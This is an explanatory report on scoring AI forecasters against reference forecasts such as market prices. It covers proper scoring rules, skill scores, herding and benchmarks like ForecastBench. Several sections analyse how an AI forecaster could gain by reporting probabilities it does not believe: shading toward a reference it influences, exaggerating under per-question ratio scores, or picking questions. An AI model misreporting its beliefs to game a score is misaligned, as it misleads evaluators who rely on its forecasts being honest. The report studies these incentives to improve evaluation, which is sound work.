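# Scoring AI forecasts against a reference forecast, and the incentives this creates

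## Forecast scores, reference forecasts and the meaning of skill

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a score. People who evaluate AI forecasters usually compare that score with the score of a reference forecast, which may be a long-run average, a market price, a group of human experts or an earlier model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people who earned that name by their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question,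 a gap that chance could easily explain. Both results are relative to a reference, so their meaning depends on which reference is used and how it enters the score.

Suppose a prediction market puts the chance that a central bank cuts interest rates next month at 60%. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. An AI system studies the same question and puts the chance at 70%. A good score should show how accurate the AI's forecast was. Since anyone can look up the market price, it should also show whether the AI's forecast improved on that price, and by how much. Readers also need some assurance that 70% is the AI's real estimate and not a number chosen to suit the scoring.

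The forecast p is the probability the forecaster reports, the belief b is the probability it actually holds, and the reference q is the probability the evaluator compares p to. Here b is 0.7, q is 0.6, and the AI chooses p. The record of a forecasting competition contains p and q but not b, and most of the difficulty in interpreting such records comes from not knowing b.

### Scores that reward the true belief

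The oldest of the standard scores came out of a complaint about weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster under evaluation may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. His remedy was to grade probabilities by their squared distance from what happened:

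Brier score = (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Lower Brier scores are better. Brier's original formula adds the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so scores range from 0 to 2. The version now usual for yes/no questions ranges from 0 to 1.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. The sign convention varies. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the log score as a penalty to minimise, whereas Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat it as a reward. This report uses the reward version, so a higher log score is better,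 whereas a lower Brier score is better.

The log and Brier scores differ most over confident mistakes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. The log score improves by 0.009 if the event happens and falls by 2.3 if it does not. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is only 0.018 larger at 99.9% than at 99%. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, though Metaculus avoids this by accepting yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%.

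Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956. The table applies it to the AI that believes 70%. Each expected score weights the two outcomes by the AI's own belief, 0.7 and 0.3.

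| Forecast p | Brier if the bank cuts | Brier if it does not | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| **70%** | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | **−0.611** |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.765 |

The Brier column follows from the formula for the expected Brier score, b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event as the forecaster sees it, and no report can change it. The second term is zero only when p equals b, but it is also small when p is near b. Repeating the market's 60%, for example, worsens the AI's expected score by 0.01. Propriety therefore guarantees that reporting b gives the best expected score, but the penalty for a modest departure is slight, and a modest outside reward can outweigh it.

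The same figures show why one question is weak evidence of skill. If 70% is exactly the right probability, the AI's score is better than the market price's by 0.07 when the bank cuts and worse by 0.13 when it does not. Its average advantage is 0.01, and it would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

Many natural-looking scores fail the test. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the right answer. A forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six earns 0.72 on average by reporting 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%. Under this score, the AI that believes 70% does best on average by forecasting 100%.

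Even specialists can make a proper score improper without noticing. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score and converts it to a scale from 0 to 100% where higher is better. They wrote that the index stayed strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards extreme answers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. Rescaling a proper score or adding a constant preserves propriety, but a nonlinear transformation may not. Although the ForecastBench ranking did not change, the mistake is a good reason to check any further arithmetic done on a proper score, including the division by a reference's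 error that many skill scores use.

Proper scores matter even when the forecaster is a computer program with no interest in its grade. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone hopes to influence the forecaster. Under an improper score, a system that reports the true probability can score worse than one that distorts it.

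Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, so the choice of proper score still matters. Suppose events have a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 20%. The Brier score favours the first, whose expected excess penalty is 0.0081, against 0.0100 for the second. The log score favours the second by a wide margin, because it heavily penalises the 1% forecast in the one case in ten when the event happens.

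### KL divergence

The log score has its own version of the extra term (p − b)². It is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes/no event, the divergence of the forecast p from the belief b is

KL(b‖p) = b ln(b/p) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − p)).

The KL divergence is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each outcome. It is zero when p and b are equal and positive otherwise. With b at 0.7 and p at 0.6, it is about 0.0216. This is the expected log score the AI loses by reporting 60%, the difference between −0.6109 and −0.6325, which the table rounds to three decimals. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) splits the expected log score, taken as a penalty, into the entropy of the event, which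 is its irreducible uncertainty, and a KL divergence that measures the forecast's error.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 1.61 if the belief is 50% and the forecast is 99%, but 0.64 if the belief is 99% and the forecast is 50%. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence more than needless vagueness. A common method of fine-tuning language models uses the same formula as a penalty, with the model's distribution over texts in place of a single probability, and the order matters there too.

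### Why a raw score needs a reference

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix together how predictable the events were and how well the forecaster did. For example, on events that happen one time in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every time and knows nothing else averages a Brier score of about 0.01, while the best possible forecaster of fair coin tosses averages 0.25. Ranked by raw score, the first forecaster looks far more capable.

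This problem affects AI evaluations. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, regularly gives AI models a new set of 500 questions, half of them from prediction markets and similar platforms. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. If those prices are about right, a forecaster who repeated them would average a Brier score below 0.05 on those questions. Models released months apart also answer different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with superforecasters who had answered in July 2024, and the two had no questions in common. ForecastBench now adjusts each score for the question's difficulty, which it estimates for market questions from the market's own Brier score.

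Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is attached to the World Meteorological Organization, defines accuracy as agreement between forecast and observation, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could do no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, and that improvement is the evidence of skill.

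Evaluators use six kinds of reference, some of them far harder to beat than others.

- Even odds give every outcome the same probability. Metaculus's Baseline score awards zero to a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question, or of 1/N on a question with N options.
- Climatology is the long-run frequency of an event. Gneiting and Raftery's example is a forecast of the 4 July maximum temperature in Seattle that draws on the local record for that date.
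- The last value carries the present forward unchanged, and meteorologists call it persistence. Economists call the equivalent a random walk: Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, measure the errors of currency forecasters against it.
- The consensus is a market price or the pooled forecast of a crowd. ForecastBench's use of market prices to set the difficulty of its market questions is one case.
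- The other forecasters can serve without any pooling of their forecasts. Metaculus's Peer score takes the average difference between one forecaster's log score and the log score of each of the others, times 100.
- An earlier model shows progress over time. Bastani and colleagues report a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later.

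Scoring against the consensus differs considerably from scoring against the other forecasters. The first method combines the forecasts and then scores the result, while the second scores each forecast and then averages the scores. A pooled forecast usually beats most of the people in the pool because their errors partly cancel, so a forecaster can score better than the average competitor but worse than the consensus. Metaculus, for example, finds that its Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts, earns a positive Peer score.

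A weak reference forecast makes every forecaster look more skilled. Bastani and colleagues calculate that GPT-4.5 had achieved 60% of the possible improvement over even odds, and superforecasters 68%. These percentages don't show whether either of them improved on the market price.

### Learning from the consensus and herding toward it

A forecast close to the market price is often no cause for suspicion, even when that price is the reference. Suppose an AI's own research leads it to estimate 80%, and it then sees that the market price is 60%. Traders may know things it does not, so it treats the price as evidence and settles on 70%. The price has lowered the AI's forecast by ten points, but it did so by changing the AI's belief b, so a report of 70% is honest.

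Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, make this precise for a forecast of a quantity such as inflation. Everyone shares a public estimate μ, and each forecaster also has a private signal s. When both kinds of information have normally distributed errors, the honest forecast is a weighted average:

f = (νμ + τs) / (ν + τ),

where ν and τ are the precisions of the public and private information, a precision being one divided by the variance. If the public estimate is 2%, the private signal 3%, and the public estimate three times as precise, the honest forecast is 2.25%. It lies much nearer to the consensus than to the forecaster's own data, with no strategy involved.

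Strategic herding happens at the next step, when the forecaster turns a belief into a report. An AI that believes 70% but reports 63% because the market is at 60% is herding. If it reports 80% instead, it is exaggerating its disagreement with the market. Meteorologists, following Allan Murphy, call the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement consistency, and both practices reduce it. As the table showed, neither practice improves the AI's expected reward if that reward depends only on a proper score. Marinovic and colleagues attribute both to other incentives. Forecasters who worry about their reputation move toward the consensus, while those competing for a prize that only the best forecaster wins move away from it.

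Learning is hard to distinguish from herding by looking at forecasts alone. When GPT-4.5 saw the market prices in ForecastBench, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues call this copying, and it does mean the scores reveal little about the model's own forecasting ability. But it does not establish strategic herding, because a model with nothing to add to a good price should believe that price. The human superforecasters saw prices too, and Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A written reason like that is at least some evidence about the forecaster's belief, b. The numbers alone are weaker evidence, and Dominus cautions that a forecast's resemblance to a price does not reveal how the forecaster arrived at it.

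Economists have had the same difficulty with far more data. Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies over up to three decades, typically with 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. One test, which related changes in a forecaster's predictions to the forecaster's distance from the current consensus, suggested herding in 86% of cases. Using the previous consensus instead lowered the figure to 44%. Tests based on forecast errors pointed more often toward exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences among forecasters to differing views and noise. They also note that forecasters may cluster for reasons unrelated to the consensus, which can make independent judgements look like imitation.

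## Subtracting the reference's score

The simplest way to bring a reference into a score is to score the reference on the same question and take the difference. For the log score, this is the forecast's score minus the reference's. Evaluators usually reverse the subtraction for the Brier score, so that a positive difference always means an improvement:

Brier difference = (q − o)² − (p − o)²

Log difference = ln(p/q) if the event happens, ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it does not.

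If a forecaster wants the best expected score and cannot influence the reference, neither formula gives it a new reason to move its forecast toward or away from the reference.

### The expected difference

Under the forecaster's belief b, its forecast has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)², and the reference has one of b(1 − b) + (q − b)². Subtraction removes the uncertainty term that the two share:

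Expected Brier difference = (q − b)² − (p − b)².

With the log score, the entropy of the event cancels in the same way and leaves two KL divergences:

Expected log difference = KL(b‖q) − KL(b‖p).

In both cases the expected difference is the distance from the belief to the reference, minus the distance from the belief to the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery define such a distance for every proper score, so the same formula holds for all of them. The forecaster controls only the forecast p, which affects only the second distance, and that distance is smallest when p equals the belief b.

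The table returns to the AI that believes 70% while the market price is 60%.

| Forecast p | Brier difference if the bank cuts | Brier difference if it does not | Expected Brier difference | Expected log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the market price) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | +0.0375 | −0.0625 | +0.0075 | +0.016 |
| **70%** (the belief) | +0.07 | −0.13 | **+0.01** | **+0.022** |
| 80% | +0.12 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.007 |
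| 90% | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.03 | −0.132 |

Suppose the AI believes an event has a 70% chance and the reference is a market price of 60%. Under the Brier score, reporting 70% has an expected gain of 0.01 over the reference, and copying the price gains nothing. Reporting 80% also has an expected gain of zero, because 80% is as far from the AI's belief as the price is. Reporting 90% has an expected loss of 0.03. The log score penalizes exaggeration more, so even reporting 80% has a small expected loss.

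The expected difference under the Brier score can also be written as d(2e − d), where d = p − q is the forecaster's departure from the reference and e = b − q is the departure its belief justifies. The difference rises as d moves from zero to e, then falls back to zero when d reaches 2e. It is negative if the forecaster departs further than that, or in the opposite direction from the one its belief justifies.

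An honest forecaster can still lose to the reference. The forecaster's long-run result depends on the true chance of the event, which takes the place of b in the formula. If the true chance of a rate cut is 62%, the honest report of 70% scores 0.006 worse on average than the market's 60%.

### What the subtraction changes

Subtracting the reference's score changes the safe forecast from 50%, which always gets a raw Brier score of 0.25, to the reference itself, which always scores zero. This doesn't matter to a forecaster that cares only about its expected score, but one that dislikes risk may copy the reference, giving up an expected gain of 0.01 to avoid a possible loss of 0.13.

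Subtracting the reference's score also changes how results look. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, revisits a group of ForecastBench questions on which the best earlier language-model forecaster had a respectable-looking Brier score of 0.109. This was worse than the market price's 0.096, and the model, which had the price in its prompt, would have done better by repeating it. The AIA system also saw the price and scored 0.075, an improvement of 0.021 on the market.

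Differences from a good reference are often tiny. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four frontier models forecast all 104 matches as a win, a draw or a loss. Their Brier score adds the squared errors over the three outcomes, so it runs higher than the yes/no version. The betting market scored 0.4688 and the models scored between 0.4705 and 0.4828, so every model's difference from the market is negative, by as little as 0.0017. But on the log score, two of the four models beat the market, by 0.001 and 0.004. A difference this small can change sign with the choice of score, and 104 matches are too few to distinguish it from zero.

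According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), an advantage of one bit in log score means that the forecast gave, on average, twice as much probability to what happened as the reference did. One bit is 0.693 in natural logarithms, so the AI's expected advantage of 0.0216 over the market price means it put about 2% more probability on the actual outcome. Wheatcroft (2019) points out in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that the average score difference over a sample is an unbiased estimate of the true difference between two forecasting systems.

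Subtraction also affects who has a reason to take part. Suppose a platform pays one dollar minus the Brier score for each forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing can earn 75 cents a question by always forecasting 50%. If the platform instead pays the reference's Brier score minus the forecaster's, a forecaster who agrees with the reference expects nothing, and one who disagrees expects a profit.

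Expecting to beat the reference is not evidence of skill. Lad and Sanfilippo (2018) proved in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* that two forecasters with different probabilities each expect to outscore the other. The AI, which believes the probability is 70%, expects to beat the market price by 0.01, while a trader who believes it is 60% expects the AI to lose by 0.01. At most one of them can be right, so paying by the difference in scores attracts overconfident forecasters as well as informed ones.

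Joshua Teitelbaum, writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, described a contract devised by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. The client pays an expert a fixed fee, plus the Brier score of the client's own prior estimate, minus the Brier score of the expert's forecast. An expert who knows the true probability does best by reporting it. An expert who knows nothing and judges each option by its worst case does best by repeating the client's estimate, which guarantees the fixed fee. Any other report might be further from the truth and earn less. Teitelbaum considers this worst-case attitude perhaps the strongest assumption in the argument. An uninformed but overconfident expert would report a mistaken belief and expect to profit from it.

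Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, used a rival expert's forecast as the reference and looked for a fixed sum that would make uninformed experts decline the contract. Suppose an uninformed expert thinks the truth could be either 20% or 80%. Its safest report is 50%, which has an expected loss of 0.09 if the rival knows the truth. If the fixed sum is below 0.09, the worst case is a loss, so the expert declines. An informed expert always expects at least the fixed sum, so it accepts. However, the sum Barreras and Riascos use in their proof is too large. It is half the squared distance between the two possible truths, but the limit is a quarter. In this example their sum would be 0.18, which leaves the uninformed expert 0.09 ahead even in the worst case.

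### Why the ranking stays the same

Although subtraction moves the zero point, it does not reorder forecasters who answer the same questions. Let Aᵢ be the reference's Brier score on question i, and let there be N questions. A forecaster's average difference is

(1/N) Σ (Aᵢ − the forecaster's Brier score on question i) = (average of Aᵢ) − (the forecaster's average Brier score).

The average of Aᵢ depends on the questions, the outcomes and the reference, but not on the forecaster, so the forecaster with the lowest average Brier score always has the highest average difference.

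The proof works for any reference, good or bad. Suppose two forecasters have average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.12. Their differences are −0.02 and −0.04 against a market price that scores 0.08 on average, and +0.15 and +0.13 against even odds, which always score 0.25. The first forecaster leads by 0.02 in both cases. The same argument applies to the log score.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) checks this result on 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. In every round, the ranking by difference from the market price was identical to the ranking by Brier score. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems and so has a stake in how benchmarks rank them, but anyone can verify the algebra by hand.

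In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt, so every difference was negative. The top combination used GPT-4o and finished 0.030 behind the market. It had the price in its prompt, as did 14 of the top 15 combinations, including itself. The "edge over the market" column put the models that best followed the price at the top, just as the Brier column did, though readers might take it for a ranking of independent insight. Measuring what a model adds to the price requires a different statistic.

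The result also depends on averaging the differences. If an evaluator instead counts how often each forecaster beats the reference, an AI can gain by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. Suppose the reference is a market price of 80% and the AI believes 70%. If the AI reports 81%, it beats the price whenever the event happens, which it expects 70% of the time. If it reports 70%, it beats the price only when the event does not happen, which it expects 30% of the time.

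### When the reference does matter

If forecasters answer different questions, the average of Aᵢ differs between them, so subtracting the reference's score can change their order. The July 2024 round included 23 superforecasters who had each answered between 20 and 56 market questions. The rank correlation between their order by Brier score and their order by difference was only 0.358. One superforecaster ranked 15th by Brier score (0.100) but first by difference (+0.071), after answering hard questions on which the market price's Brier score averaged about 0.171. Another ranked second by Brier score and ninth by difference, after answering questions on which the price's score averaged about 0.057.

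Subtraction helps here because it partly adjusts for question difficulty. A fuller adjustment estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question. The price's score depends only on the question, so the question effects account for it, and Vaticinus Research found that the adjusted ranking was the same whether or not the reference's score was subtracted. The two superforecasters came sixth and second.

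A forecaster that can choose its questions can also raise its average difference by answering only when it thinks the reference is badly wrong. Spotting those cases takes some knowledge, but the resulting average is not comparable with that of a forecaster that answered every question.

A more serious problem arises when the forecaster can influence the reference, because this changes its incentives. Suppose the reference is the average of the AI's own forecast and a rival's forecast of 60%. If the AI reports its true belief of 70%, the reference is 65% and the expected Brier difference is 0.0025. If it instead reports about 67%, the reference is about 63% and the expected difference rises to 0.0033. The AI gains by shading its forecast toward the rival's, since an honest report would improve the reference. Metaculus avoids this problem in its Peer score by comparing each forecaster only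 with the others.

Market prices can also be influenced. If the AI's owner traded enough to push the recorded price from 60% to 50%, the AI's expected difference would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 without any improvement in its forecast. Forecasters could also exploit a choice between several possible references, so Vaticinus Research recommends that the operator fix the reference for each question.

### The Alpha Score

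*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the Brier difference. AI agents forecast yes/no questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, in rounds of about seven questions. Each agent submits a sealed forecast before a deadline, and the market price at the deadline is the reference. Agents reveal their forecasts only after the deadline, so they cannot copy each other or move the reference price by publishing a forecast. The Alpha Score is the market's average Brier score minus the agent's.

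Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score to explain where a positive Alpha comes from. The decomposition groups forecasts by stated probability, such as all those near 70%, and measures two things.

- Reliability is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened. It measures calibration error, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the squared gap between how often a group's events happened and how often events happened overall. Higher is better, because the forecasts then separate likely events from unlikely ones.

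The average Brier score is the overall uncertainty of the events, plus reliability, minus resolution. The agent and the market face the same events, so the uncertainty cancels:

Alpha = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrated the split with simulated agents. One gained 0.0072 on resolution and lost 0.0028 on reliability. Another had almost the same resolution as the market and gained 0.0028 from better calibration. Prices in busy markets are already close to calibrated, so real agents probably have less to gain from calibration and would have to separate likely events from unlikely ones better than traders do. Two other simulated agents, which followed the price with random errors added, had negative Alpha. When the price equals the true probability, an error of five percentage points lowers Alpha by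 0.0025 on average.

The main difficulty is telling a real edge from luck. If the event's actual chance is t, the variance of the Brier difference on one question is

4t(1 − t)(p − q)².

An agent that copies the price always scores zero, so its score contains no information about its skill. For other agents, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many resolved forecasts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting an edge, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 rounds, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400 forecasts. They assumed that events have even odds, that questions are independent and that the agent typically departs from the price by 15 points.

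The last assumption accounts for much of the increase. An agent that still departs from the reference by 15 points but has only half the edge is less accurate when it disagrees. If an agent's forecasts exactly match the true probabilities, its expected edge is the square of its departure, so departures of 10 points give an edge of 0.01. With those departures, the same formula gives a requirement of only about 620 forecasts.

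Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest concentrating on questions where the agent disagrees strongly with the market, arguing that the standard error shrinks there. Their variance formula implies that it grows. Large disagreements can still make skill easier to detect, because an accurate agent's advantage grows with the square of the disagreement, while the standard error grows only in proportion to it. An agent that is wrong to disagree loses more when the disagreement is larger.

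Even more forecasts are needed when questions depend on one another, since seven markets on the same election may provide little more evidence than one. Evidence accumulates slowly even when questions are independent. In the simulation, three of the agents had real information about the true probabilities. After 350 forecasts each, they led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant. Detecting edges between 0.003 and 0.008 would take roughly 2,200 to 15,500 forecasts.

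## Dividing by the reference's score

A Brier difference of 0.01 is a fifth of the reference's error when the reference scores 0.05, but only a twenty-fifth when it scores 0.25. Meteorologists therefore usually express the improvement as a share of the reference's error. This is the ratio skill score:

Ratio skill score = 1 − (forecast's average Brier score) / (reference's average Brier score).

A forecast as accurate as the reference gets 0, a perfect forecast gets 1, and a forecast worse than the reference gets a negative score. Brier's ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant 30% forecast scored 0.42, so his forecasts had a skill of about 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery give a version for any score, which divides the forecast's gain over the reference by the gain a perfect forecast would make. They explain that meteorologists adopted it because weather is harder to predict in some places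 and seasons than in others. According to Wheatcroft, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use skill scores as headline measures.

Dividing by the reference's score, unlike subtracting it, can give a forecaster a better expected score for misreporting its belief, even though the Brier score itself is proper. The distortion is very large if the evaluator computes a ratio for each question, but almost disappears if the evaluator adds up the scores on many questions before dividing.

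### A separate ratio for each question

When each question has its own ratio, the score is 1 − (1 − p)²/(1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − p²/q² if it does not. A forecaster with belief b therefore has an expected score of

1 − b(1 − p)²/(1 − q)² − (1 − b)p²/q².

This is highest where its derivative with respect to p is zero, which requires

b(1 − p)/(1 − q)² = (1 − b)p/q².

Rearranging gives the best report in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

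p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × (q/(1 − q))².

A forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the odds it believes multiplied by the square of the reference's odds. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the reference forecasts that rate, and the forecaster believes tomorrow's chance is 30%. The believed odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the reference's odds are 0.25, which squares to 0.0625. The forecaster's best report is then odds of about 0.027, a probability of 2.6%.

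The forecaster thinks rain is more likely than usual, but does best by reporting that it is far less likely than usual. If the day is dry, the reference's error is 0.04, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's error by 25. If it rains, the reference's error is 0.64 and the multiplier is about 1.6. Because an error on a dry day counts 16 times as much as an equal error on a rainy one, the forecaster reports a low chance of rain to keep its error small if the day is dry.

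The ratio pushes the report toward the outcome that the reference favours, past the reference if necessary, so the result here is neither herding (a report between 20% and 30%) nor exaggeration (a report above 30%). Someone who agrees with the 20% reference should report 1.5%, and only someone who believes 80% should report 20%. With the market price at 60%, the AI that believes 70% should report 84%, which would look like ordinary exaggeration to anyone who didn't know how the score worked.

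The log score has the same defect in a milder form. If the evaluator divides the forecast's log score by the reference's on each question, the best report in the rain example is about 5.6%.

Dividing by the reference's score creates an incentive to misreport unless the reference is even odds, because a 50% forecast has an error of 0.25 whatever happens. The 60% figure for GPT-4.5's improvement over even odds is a ratio skill score, so the division created no such incentive there.

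The table shows what happens over many days when the true chance of rain is 30% and the reference is 20%.

| Forecast every day | Average of the daily ratios | One ratio of the average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| 20% (the reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% (the truth) | −0.80 | +0.05 |

Both columns use the same forecasts and outcomes. Someone who sees only "Brier skill score" in a results table cannot tell which calculation produced the number.

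### Pooling before dividing

In *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973), Murphy called these two calculations the individual and the collective skill score, and showed that both are improper. The individual score may encourage considerable hedging. The collective score generally encourages only modest hedging, and less as the collection grows. Murphy judged it approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 forecasts or more.

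Pooling helps because one question's outcome has less effect on a larger divisor. Let R be the reference's total error on all the other questions. The divisor is R + (1 − q)² if the event happens and R + q² if it does not. The best odds to report are then

b/(1 − b) × (average of 1/(R + (1 − q)²)) / (average of 1/(R + q²)),

with both averages taken over the possible outcomes of the other questions. With no other questions R is zero, and the formula is the one for a single question. As R grows, the two averages converge and the best report approaches the belief. For independent questions that all have a belief of 30% and a reference of 20%, the best reports are as follows.

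| Questions pooled | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 22.5% |
| 100 | 29.4% |

The result for 100 questions agrees with Murphy's threshold, but ten questions still leave a distortion of more than seven points. The questions must also be independent for pooling to work. If ten questions with the same reference all depend on one election and always resolve the same way, the pooled ratio equals the ratio for a single question, and the best report is 2.6% again.

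Specialists have disagreed about whether the ratio is proper. Gneiting and Raftery call skill scores of this form "generally improper", and they reject the meteorologist Simon Mason's 2004 argument that the Brier skill score is proper, saying it rests on unjustified approximations. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain that the answer depends on how the evaluator sets the reference's score. If the evaluator fixes it in advance, for example from earlier weather records, the divisor is a constant and the ratio is as proper as the Brier score. If the evaluator takes the reference from the frequency of rain on the days being evaluated, as Brier's 30% did, the ratio is proper only in the limit of a large sample. Their earlier slides, *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, listed the Brier skill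 score as strictly proper without making this distinction.

### Bias in small samples

Nobody has to hedge for the ratio to mislead. Wheatcroft considered two systems that forecast a quantity with independent random errors of the same typical size. The true skill of either relative to the other is zero. Over N forecasts, however, the expected ratio skill score based on squared error is

1 − N/(N − 2),

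which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. The bias arises because the errors of the reference are in the denominator. When the reference is lucky, its error is close to zero and the ratio can become enormous. When it is unlucky, the ratio can only fall toward zero. These cases do not balance, so the system under evaluation looks worse than it is.

Wheatcroft then simulated yes/no questions. For each question he drew two forecasts at random and tossed a coin to decide which was the true probability, so neither system was better on average. The skill-score versions of the Brier and log scores were biased in small samples, while the plain differences were not. The bias would also make significance tests find the reference superior too often. He recommends testing the differences by bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly redraws the sample from itself to see how much the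 average varies.

His other objection is that a score of 1 requires knowing every outcome in advance. In the rain example, a forecaster who knows that the true chance is 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against the reference's 0.22, so the pooled ratio is only about 0.05. No forecaster with the same information could do better, yet the ratio makes it look as if 95% of the possible improvement remains. Dividing by the gain of a forecast that gives the true probabilities would solve this, but evaluators don't know those probabilities.

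Wheatcroft concludes that evaluators should report plain scores and differences. His case is strongest for the log score, because readers can tell from a difference in bits, but not from a ratio, how much more probability the forecast gave to the outcome than the reference did. His case is weaker for the Brier score, whose units he concedes are hard to interpret with or without division. Readers also cannot tell from a difference of 0.01 alone whether it is a large or small share of the reference's error, which was the reason for dividing.

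### Proper scores with a reference built in

The ratio is flawed because its divisor depends on the outcome. Statisticians have designed scores that adjust for the reference without this flaw.

Robert Winkler proposed one in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994). He objected that the usual proper scores are symmetric, in the sense that a well-calibrated forecaster always has its worst expected score at 50%. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who can correctly identify days with a 50% chance has learned a great deal, yet the Brier score is at its worst on exactly those days. Winkler's quadratic rule moves the low point to the reference:

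Winkler score = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] / T,

where T is (1 − q)² if p is at or above q, and q² if p is below it. The reference scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, as with the ratio. The divisor depends on which side of the reference the forecast falls, but not on what happens. A report on the wrong side has a negative expected difference, and no positive divisor can make it attractive. On the right side the divisor is constant, so the best report is the belief. Winkler applied the rule to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

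Families of such rules followed. *Scoring Rules, Generalized Entropy, and Utility Maximization* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2008) related scoring rules to information measures from other disciplines. Their follow-up, *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* (2009), constructed strictly proper rules that measure a forecast's value relative to a baseline distribution, their term for the reference. These rules can also take account of the order of outcomes, so that a forecast of a temperature range gets some credit for probability placed near the temperature that occurred.

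Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, write out the two-outcome versions as penalties. Turned into a reward, the power family is

[(r/s)^(γ−1) − 1]/(γ − 1) − [p^γ/q^(γ−1) + (1 − p)^γ/(1 − q)^(γ−1) − 1]/γ,

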